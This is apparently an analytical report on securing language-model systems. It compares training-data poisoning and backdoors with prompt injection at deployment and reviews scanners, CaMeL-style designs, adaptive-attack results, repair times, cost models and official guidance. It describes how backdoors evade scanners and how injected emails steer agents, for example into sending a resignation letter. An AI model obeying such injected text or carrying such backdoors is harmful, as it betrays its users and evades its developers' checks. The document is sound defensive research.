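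The 38.5% comes from a job that took under seven minutes, and the share would be different in pretraining. By the usual rules of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on one. A rewriter with 8 billion parameters would add about a third to the compute needed to train a model of its own size, but under 1% to the compute needed to train one with 400 billion. Reading the originals and the trusted examples would take more compute, but the expense is still unlikely to stop a large developer.

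More seriously, the backdoor still worked on nearly a third of triggered prompts, even though the attackers had not planned for rewriting. An attacker who expects it can put the poison in the text's meaning, which a good rewrite preserves. Graf and colleagues planted plain claims about rival companies, and these mostly survived rewriting. The rewriter is also a model that reads untrusted text, and Huang and colleagues used hidden instructions to take over a model doing a similar job.

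### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

If poison gets past these defences, the developer has a model that passes every ordinary test and may or may not contain a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. This makes the model recite fragments of its training data, and a backdoored model tends to recite the poisoned examples most.
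2. It picks out strings that stand out in the recited text.
3. It inserts each string into ordinary prompts and looks for two effects. A backdoored model attends to its trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes far less random, because it is about to give the attacker's fixed response.
4. It ranks the strings by how strongly they produce these effects.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In some models, a single token is enough.

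*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. That is a real advance on having no way to search, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

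The method relies on the model having memorized the poisoned data and on the trigger producing a predictable response. Microsoft reports that it works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. The gibberish backdoor in the 250-document experiments makes output more random, so it would not produce the drop in randomness that the scanner is designed to detect. Microsoft also planted its test backdoors by fine-tuning, and a model may reproduce much less of the poisoned data when it consists of a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining.

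A backdoor can also respond to a subject or way of talking instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model's internal activity with that of a second model, did make that text stand out. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes a different obstacle, the composite backdoor, which has one trigger in the developer's standing instructions and another in the user's message. Training teaches the model to ignore either trigger alone.

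Defenders can also search for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model's parameters with those it started from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does this with small models, both detecting backdoors and recovering their triggers. In one run, the first version of its test flagged two of six clean models because their learning rate had been lower. After a correction for the overall size of the parameter change, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. In one model family, though, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the alarm threshold, which was based on a single clean model.

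The comparison suits a company that fine-tunes a trusted model on untrusted data. It helps little against poisoned pretraining, because the developer has no clean earlier version to compare with. Both methods require the model's parameters, so customers who can access a model only through its provider's servers can't use them.

### Removing a backdoor and replacing copies

A developer who finds the trigger can, with little effort, block it in incoming text within hours, train the model against the hidden behaviour, and search the corpus for the trigger so that the next model does not learn it again. Souly and colleagues found that 100 training examples against a known behaviour greatly weakened it. Blocking works less well when the trigger is an ordinary string. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter can't strip normal file paths from users' requests without making the agent less useful.

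Removing a backdoor is harder when the defender doesn't know the trigger, and published assessments differ on how hard. Halloran and Bhatt write that nobody yet knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives a more hopeful assessment of targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models tested. This method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, as the unknown trigger would, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) instead relies on the idea that an unknown backdoor shares internal mechanisms with one the defender has planted on purpose. With either method, a developer who never found the trigger can't easily check that the backdoor is gone.

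The reliable way to repair a poisoned model is to retrain it on data collected before the attack or vetted since. This costs about as much as the original training run and takes months for a large model. The developer also has to know which data to leave out. If the poisoned data entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the model from before that stage and lose much less work.

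Replacing every copy of a compromised model may be harder than producing a repaired version. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can switch every customer to a new version at once. Once a developer has published the parameters, it can only warn the people who downloaded them. Some will have fine-tuned the model, renamed it and built it into products, and some will never see the warning.

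### Screening inputs and outputs in use

The simplest defence at deployment is to screen the model's inputs or outputs with a classifier. An input classifier blocks messages and documents that look like attacks before they reach the model. An output classifier checks each answer before it reaches the user. The operator can replace either classifier without retraining the model.

False alarms limit how strict these classifiers can be. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, 100 of them attacks, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. It blocks 90 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate messages. Most companies wouldn't accept that, so they raise the threshold and catch fewer attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found that no detector was best on every kind of data. Larger neural models did better overall,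 but a simple detector based on word counts did surprisingly well on harmless messages that resemble attacks.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of filters that screen documents from a retrieval store. Twelve omitted a figure that operators need, the false-alarm rate at the threshold the filter would use. At least eight tested the filter on poisoned documents that repeated the user's question word for word. This repetition is easy to spot, and an attacker could avoid it.

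Hard-coded rules can be more reliable than classifiers within a narrow area. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a model's standing instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them over as many as 500 rounds of ten attempts. All the defences that relied on a model's judgement failed, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. Most had leaked only fragments in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much safer. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on a filter that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

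That perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers detected leaks by searching answers for the secrets and for other text from the instructions, which is nearly what the filter itself did. An answer that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the filter and would not have been counted as a leak. The researchers work mostly for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The filter is still worth having for passwords and keys, but it can't detect harm that the operator hasn't written down in advance.

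### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Some designs accept that outside text may fool a model and arrange the system so that this matters less. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It splits the work between two models. Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to pay the plumber's invoice:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
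2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the invoice, a quarantined model with no tools reads it and returns the amount and account number.
4. The interpreter labels these values with their source. Before the payment, it checks them against a policy, for example that money may go only to accounts the user has paid before.

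Text hidden in the invoice can't make the assistant forward the user's mail, because the program has no such step and the model reading the invoice can't add one. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can change only the value in a variable. A false account number would still reach the payment step, so the policy has to block it. CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, and *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify a plan before it runs.

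Ten defences, including CaMeL, went through a common test in 2026. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used a language model to rewrite injections over six rounds, with no information except how often each version succeeded. These are some of the attack success rates for agents running on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
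| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. Fixed attacks made the filters look much better than they were, as they had with the 12 defences defeated earlier. Designs that limited actions worked better, and CaMeL was the most effective overall. CaMeL and a similar design called ROPE track where each value came from, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker if the policies are right. Several of the researchers also developed ROPE, so its good results need independent confirmation.

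The defences reduced the agent's usefulness, which Ma and colleagues measured as the share of tasks it completed when nobody was attacking it. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced that share by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed harmless text the agent needed. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT lowered the share from 70.2% to 45.6%. ROPE and Progent, another system that restricts tool calls, lowered it by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL lowered it more than any other defence on four of the five models.

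*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's performance penalty comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing plans. Many of the models in the *AutoDojo* test were small and cheap, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also identifies a weakness in systems with several agents. If one agent passes on outside text as a request, the next agent's planning model may read the injected instruction directly and write it into a plan.

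The user's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked best when the user let outside text decide what to do, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard on 54.2% of such tasks, compared with 17.3% of tasks the user had fully specified. An injection in a to-do list can look like any other item, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect. Designs that limit the agent's actions resisted these attacks, but often by allowing it only to read, so it could not carry out the to-do list.

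### How quickly a live system can recover

In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined two software flaws with a prompt injection to take over the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Another flaw in the same product took up to two weeks to fix, according to a press release from Aurascape (2025), the security company that reported it. EchoLeak took about four months to fix. Companies are more likely to publicise fast repairs, so repairs may typically take longer than the first two did.

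A live system can also recover by learning from attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that, like GPT-Red, attacks the company's own products. It targets the Atlas browser agent and has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't. In one attack, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email written by the model got it to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and moved every Atlas user to it. The company still expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved. Huang and colleagues showed that learning from attacks also gives an attacker a way to poison the defence.

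Suppose that after each fix attackers need b days to find another way in, and the provider needs r days to notice and close it. The system is then open to attack for this share of the time:

r / (r + b)

If b is 30 days, a one-day repair leaves the system open 3% of the time, a two-week repair 32% and a four-month repair 80%. Fast repair therefore helps a great deal even if no repair lasts. Each fix may also make the next attack harder. The UK AI Security Institute spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI strengthened them, and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, finding an attack that worked on every request took sophisticated methods and set off many alarms. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. It would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they found such an attack, which weakens the argument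 that anyone can probe a live system indefinitely.

If nobody notices a backdoor, r is the time the model stays in use. The table compares the main cases, though its times for backdoors are rough judgements.

| Problem | Repair | Time once someone finds it | What can undo the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that gets past a filter | New rule or retrained classifier | Hours to weeks | A reworded attack |
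| False document in a retrieval store | Delete it | Minutes | Another false document |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | Block the trigger, then train against the behaviour | Hours, then days or weeks | A variant of the trigger |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | Retrain on vetted data | Months | Poison that the vetting missed |
| Backdoor in published parameters | Warn everyone who has a copy | Never complete | Copies that nobody replaces |

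How hard an attack is to repair depends more on whether the developer has found the trigger than on the stage at which the attack happened. Once the developer knows the trigger, the first repair for a poisoned model is the same kind of filter that stops an injection attack.

### Whether limits on actions guard against both stages

If neither data filters nor model scanners are reliable, the remaining option is to control what the model does, whatever causes it. Hu and colleagues recommend this for their own backdoor. The agent has to download and run the attacker's script no matter how the trigger arrives, so an operator can run the agent in a sandbox, allow connections only to approved sites, or require a person to confirm risky commands. The same measures would stop an attack that used instructions injected into a web page to prompt the same download.

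The protection depends on what the limit checks. CaMeL treats its planning model as trusted because that model sees only the user's request. But an ordinary-string backdoor has its trigger in the user's request, so the planning model could write the attacker's command into the program. A policy that only bars values from outside sources might let the attacker's address through, because the address came from the trusted planner. ROPE's rule that sensitive values must come from the user should block the address, and so should a list of approved sites. These are inferences from the designs, because the *AutoDojo* tests covered only injected text.

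Limits on a model's actions work best when the task doesn't require the harmful action. They can't stop a planted medical falsehood, because the harm comes from the answer itself, so someone has to check the answer against a reliable source.

Subtly flawed code is the hardest case, because the operator permits the agent to write code. A backdoor, an injected web page or a poisoned library example could each lead an agent to leave a weakness in a login system. The sandbox protects the developer's computer while the agent works, but the flawed code does its harm later, when customers run it outside the sandbox. Code review and automated security tests may find the weakness, whichever attack caused it. Nobody has shown that pretraining poison can teach an agent to tailor flaws to each program, but an attacker who uses an injection can write the instruction for a particular project.

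Requiring human approval protects users less than it appears to. None of the 15 people who reviewed altered setup instructions in the README experiment noticed the attack, and someone who approves 50 harmless commands a day will probably approve the next one even if it is harmful. OpenAI advises Atlas users to read confirmation requests carefully, give the agent narrow tasks, and keep it logged out of accounts it doesn't need. The last two precautions don't require the user to recognise an attack.

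### Experiments that would settle the comparison

No study has measured detection and repair at both stages under the same conditions. Such a study could start from one clean, half-trained model and continue its training many times, with poison in some runs and none in others. The payloads should include fixed commands, false facts and flawed code. Auditors who didn't know which models were poisoned would get a fixed budget to find the backdoors and remove them. A team with the same budget would defend a live agent built on the clean model against adaptive attackers trying to cause the same harms. At both stages, the researchers would record the share of attacks found, the days until discovery, the cost of repair, the loss of usefulness, and how often a new attack succeeded afterwards.

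When testing a scanner, the number of clean models matters as much as the number of poisoned ones. Researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. The test of Microsoft's scanner used 13. Using small models would make a larger test practical, though researchers would also need a few large ones to check that the results carry over.

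Providers already have much of the evidence on how well attacks at deployment can be detected and repaired. For each incident, they could publish four dates: when the attack first appeared in their logs, when someone noticed it, when the fix went out, and when an attack of the same kind next succeeded. If the time between a fix and the next successful attack grows with each fix, repair at deployment is making lasting progress. For poisoning, the most important evidence is how often auditors find backdoors that have varied output and no fixed trigger. Finding most of them within weeks would greatly weaken the claim that poison stays hidden for a model's whole life, while missing most of them would mean that keeping poison out of the training data is far more useful than searching for it afterwards.

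## How each view sets defensive priorities

Companies have to set security budgets now, without the experiments that would show which stage is most vulnerable. People who hold the three views mostly agree on which defences are useful. They disagree about which to buy first, which can wait and who should be responsible for them.

### What each view buys first

Someone who thinks deployment is the weaker stage protects the live system first, through red-teaming (attacking the system on purpose to find its flaws), monitoring, and least privilege (giving a program only the access its task requires). A company can often narrow an agent's permissions quickly, and can check the benefit by running the same attacks before and after. Audits of training data and scans for backdoors come later, because few recorded attacks have used poisoned data or backdoors. The organisation that runs the system does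 most of the work, since it decides which tools the model can call and which files it can open. The risk is that poisoned data and backdoors, which this approach addresses later, are also the slowest problems to repair.

Someone who thinks data collection is the weaker stage starts before training, with provenance records, signed datasets and limits on where data may come from and who may change it. A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone can check it, and it stops matching if a single character of the file changes. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes a thorough version of this defense. The owner of a dataset signs the original, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. The changes go into a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite.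 If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer aborts the run and audits the whole database.

A signature proves only that data hasn't changed since someone signed it. It would expose an employee who later altered the labels, much as a published hash exposes a swapped picture. But if a web page was already poisoned when the crawler copied it, the developer signs the poison too. Crawled pages have no trusted original, according to the NSA guidance, which suggests checking whether sources agree, for example by keeping an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need many websites, but the Pravda network already has about 150. The rule would also discard accurate material that only one site publishes.

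On this view, repeated jailbreak testing and filter tuning can wait, because a provider can change a filter after an attack but can't easily remove something a model has learned. The defenses have to come from model developers, the maintainers of public datasets and even websites that publish snapshots of their content, such as Wikipedia. A business that buys a finished model can do little except question its supplier.

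Supporters of the lifecycle view spend first on trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, from a non-profit that publishes free security guidance (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), identifies five such points in a system with a retrieval store. In an office assistant, the controls might be:

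1. **Ingestion.** Only named staff can add documents to the store.
2. **Indexing.** Only the indexing program can write to the search index. Someone who can edit the index can change what a search returns without touching any document.
3. **Retrieval.** A search returns only documents that the user has the right to open.
4. **Augmentation.** The software marks retrieved text as outside material and logs which documents it used, so that an investigator can later trace a bad answer to its source.
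5. **Generation.** Separate software checks the answer for outside links, and checks any tool call against the user's permissions.

A control also has to fail safely. If the assistant carries on when the permission check in step 3 fails, an attacker can get past the check by making it fail. Removing a document from a shared folder doesn't automatically remove its copies from the index, so those have to be deleted too.

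The lifecycle view postpones perfecting any single filter or model. Its practical weakness is that often nobody is responsible for what passes between components, as when one team runs the index and another runs the assistant. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes a 2022 proposal by Zhang and Jaskolka to give security duties to everyone involved, from business leads to data scientists and the engineers who run the system. Controls at every boundary are also expensive, and each can block legitimate work. OWASP warns that controls which alter the training process can have side effects on the model's ordinary behaviour, so adopting every control is not a safe default.

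### A worked budget

All the figures in this example are invented. A company fine-tunes a model and runs a customer-service agent on it. Attackers make 10,000 attempts a year on the live agent, 0.1% of them succeed, and each success costs $20,000. The company also puts the yearly chance that its model acquires a working backdoor at 2%, the chance that someone then uses it at 30%, and the loss if they do at $30 million. By the expected-loss formula:

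Live attacks: 10,000 × 0.1% × $20,000 = $200,000 a year

Poisoning: 2% × 30% × $30 million = $180,000 a year

Deployment looks slightly worse. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other five alone.

| Input | Starting value | The totals are equal at | Changed value | Live attacks | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 | $160,000 | $180,000 |
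| Success rate per attempt | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.05% | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Loss per live success | $20,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 |
| Chance of a working backdoor | 2% | 2.2% | 3% | $200,000 | $270,000 |
| Chance that someone uses it | 30% | 33.3% | 50% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Loss if they do | $30 million | $33.3 million | $40 million | $200,000 | $240,000 |

Changing any input by a little over a tenth is enough to reverse the ranking, and no company knows these inputs that precisely. The chance of a backdoor is the least certain input. If it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, the yearly loss from poisoning ranges from $18,000 to $1.8 million.

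As in the earlier backdoor example, the company can choose by value per dollar, the loss a defence removes divided by its cost, without ranking the stages. Suppose it has three options:

| Defence | Yearly cost | Effect | Loss removed | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second injection filter | $40,000 | Cuts the live success rate by a quarter | $50,000 | $1.25 |
| Source checks on fine-tuning data | $20,000 | Halves the chance of a working backdoor | $90,000 | $4.50 |
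| Narrower permissions for the agent | $50,000 | Halves the loss from a live success and from a used backdoor | $190,000 | $3.80 |

The source checks are the best first purchase, even though live attacks have the larger total expected loss. After the checks reduce the expected loss from poisoning to $90,000, the narrower permissions are still worth buying because they would remove another $145,000 in expected losses, or $2.90 per dollar spent. The permissions would reduce the loss from live attacks to $100,000. The second filter would have been worth buying on its own, but it would then remove only $25,000 at a cost of $40,000. Together, the checks and permissions cost $70,000 and cut the company's total expected loss from $380,000 to $145,000.

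Choosing defences by value per dollar can be a mistake when the budget is tight. With exactly $50,000, the company can't afford both of the better defences, and it should buy the permissions, which remove more than twice as much loss as the source checks. A company that classes permissions as a deployment defence and counts only the live attacks they stop would miss $90,000 of the $190,000 they save.

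If the source checks halve the chance of a backdoor, whatever that chance is, the same figures make them the better first purchase per dollar when the chance is above about 1.5%, and the permissions better when it is below. Two people who disagree about which stage is weaker will still buy the same thing first if their estimates of that chance fall on the same side of 1.5%.

The $30 million loss has only a 0.6% chance of happening in any year, but it might close the company. A small company could therefore reasonably pay more than the expected loss to prevent it, or refuse to connect the agent to anything that could cause a loss that large.

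### Three organisations

The company in the example could choose among all three defences because it trained the model further and ran the agent itself. Many organisations control less than that, and some control more but face different attackers.

| Organisation | Start with | Then | Can usually wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that pretrains models | Data sources and records, before each training run | Red-teaming before release, then monitoring | Certificates from outside suppliers |
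| Firm that runs an agent on a bought model | The agent's permissions | The retrieval store, then monitoring | Searching the model for backdoors |
| Hospital that trains its own image classifier | Records of scans, labels and downloaded material | Access to the network, then monitoring of results | Defences against repeated outside queries |

The developer puts data first partly because of timing. It can check a corpus with little effort before a training run, and a mistake found afterwards may mean repeating the run. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang match each type of attacker with defences. Against someone who can influence training data, they list provenance records, deduplication, signed datasets, scans for poison, and private tests that the developer keeps out of the training data. The developer should also save copies of the model during training, so that it can return to a version from before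 a bad batch of data.

The NSA guidance adds that a developer can dilute a small amount of poisoned data with more clean data until the model "forgets" it. That may help against poisoning that makes a model worse overall, but probably not against backdoors with rare triggers.

The developer still needs to attend to the live model, because it is the only one of the three organisations that can retrain the underlying language model against the attacks that red-teamers find. Every customer benefits when it does. Checks before release matter even more if the developer plans to publish the parameters.

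A firm that buys a model can't inspect its pretraining data, and it can't scan the model for backdoors if the provider hosts it. The firm does control what its agent can reach. OWASP uses a test called the lethal trifecta, which it credits to the programmer Simon Willison. An attacker can steal data through an agent when three conditions hold at once: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model or a connected agent has access to sensitive data, and the model or agent can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft.

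Suppose the firm's agent answers customers' emails about their orders. It must read mail from strangers and reply to it, so the firm can't remove the first condition or the last. But the firm can set up the order system to release only the records of the customer who has logged in to the conversation. The system would then reject a request for everybody's orders, whether a hidden instruction or a backdoor in the bought model had caused it. The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can issue refunds also needs a spending cap, because an attacker can steal money without extracting any data.

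The retrieval store comes next, and OWASP advises companies to treat it like training data. After that, the firm can press its supplier. The NSA guidance says buyers should strongly consider demanding formal certification that a model is free of known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, since a developer that had never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it. The guidance also says developers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results, which would be more informative than the certification. A small customer may get neither from a large supplier, but it can still test each new version of the model on its own tasks before switching. Such tests will catch ordinary faults more often than backdoors.

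The hospital's situation is nearly the reverse. Its classifier reads scans from the hospital's own machines, so outsiders can't query it thousands of times, and prompt injection doesn't apply because the classifier follows no written instructions. An evasion attacker would need access to the hospital's equipment or network to alter a scan before the classifier reads it, and could probably use that access to reach the training data as well. Corrupted labels could endanger every patient with the same condition until somebody notices, rather than just the one whose scan was altered.

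The hospital should therefore start by recording where each scan came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Public images and pretrained models need the closest attention, because they are the main way in for an attacker with no access to the building or network. A hospital's training set is also small enough for staff to check by hand. A second clinician could label the test set independently, so that one person's false labels don't end up in both the training set and the test set.

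For healthcare, the NSA guidance emphasises continuous monitoring for data drift, in which new inputs gradually come to differ from the training data. It treats slow change as a sign of drift and abrupt change as a sign of an attack. A hospital would be unwise to rely on this rule, because a new scanner can change every image overnight, and a backdoor changes nothing until its trigger appears. Monitoring is still worthwhile, because a classifier affected by drift can harm patients too.

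### What official guidance asks for at each stage

Three official or semi-official documents cover much of this ground. Two are voluntary, and the EU AI Act is law.

| Stage | OWASP list for language-model applications, 2026 | AI data security guidance from NSA, CISA and partners, 2025 | EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Ranks supply chain fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth | Provenance records, hashes, signatures, certificates from suppliers | Suitable data of recorded origin; measures against poisoning |
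| Training and testing | Counts attacks on fine-tuning as poisoning | Secure training systems; new tests whenever data or user feedback is added | Measures against tampering with pretrained components |
| Deployment | Ranks prompt injection first; limits on tools and permissions | Access controls, secure interfaces, monitoring for anomalies and drift | Measures against manipulated inputs; limits on harmful feedback loops |

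The OWASP list is the most recent, with a third edition published in August 2026. Prompt injection stayed at the top. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third, while supply chain and poisoning each fell one place. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, quotes the edition's central advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't break anything important. In September OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over an Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent runs.

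The OWASP ranking seems to favour the deployment view, but the evidence behind it is mixed. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, according to Invicti, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies defending heavily against it, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

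That may well be true, but people could use the same argument to keep any widely feared risk at the top of the list, however few incidents there were. People who worry about poisoning argue similarly that backdoors stay out of the records because nobody finds them. The choice of databases might also explain the low count. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in widely used software, so an injection against one company's private assistant might never get an entry.

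OWASP wrote this list for people who build applications on language models, most of whom never pretrain one. Its ranking of poisoning in fifth place is therefore a reasonable guide for the firm that bought its model, but much less useful to a developer that pretrains models. The list does not cover the hospital's image classifier.

The NSA guidance comes closer to the data view. It covers every stage of the lifecycle, but the three risks it examines in depth are the data supply chain, poisoned data and drift. Prompt injection isn't one of them, although the UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the guidance and David C of the Centre later wrote that injection may never have a complete fix. The omission reflects the document's explicit focus on data more than a judgement about the weakest stage. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance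 to US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

Some of the guidance covers both stages. It says that user feedback needs the same protection as the original training data, which would apply to the spam filter's "report" button and to the jailbreak classifier that Huang and colleagues poisoned. It also says that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data shouldn't use it until there are better ways to establish trust. A hospital can follow that advice, but a developer of large language models mostly can't. For such developers, the guidance calls only for best efforts at filtering, because nobody has a proven method at that scale.

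The guidance dates from May 2025, and no revision seems to have replaced it. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, still cites the 2025 text in an article promoting a February 2027 conference. The guidance predates the 250-document study and most of the work on poisoned agents, which probably explains its confident claims about dilution.

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply to systems that the law classes as high-risk, which include software for screening job applicants and many medical devices. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It also covers where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. It doesn't mention attackers, and a dataset with a few hundred well-written poisoned examples might still look representative. Article 15 requires providers to take measures,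 where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't rank these attacks by importance or mention prompt injection, though "inputs designed to cause mistakes" probably covers the latter.

Neither article is in force for these systems yet. The duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

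The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A firm that builds a CV-screening agent on a model it bought would probably count as the provider, and would have to address poisoning in a model whose training data it has never seen. Other parts of the Act oblige the model's developer to give such customers technical documentation, but not the training data. The hospital may not be covered at all. A medical device is high-risk under the Act only if an outside body must approve it, and EU law waives that approval for some devices that hospitals make for their own use.
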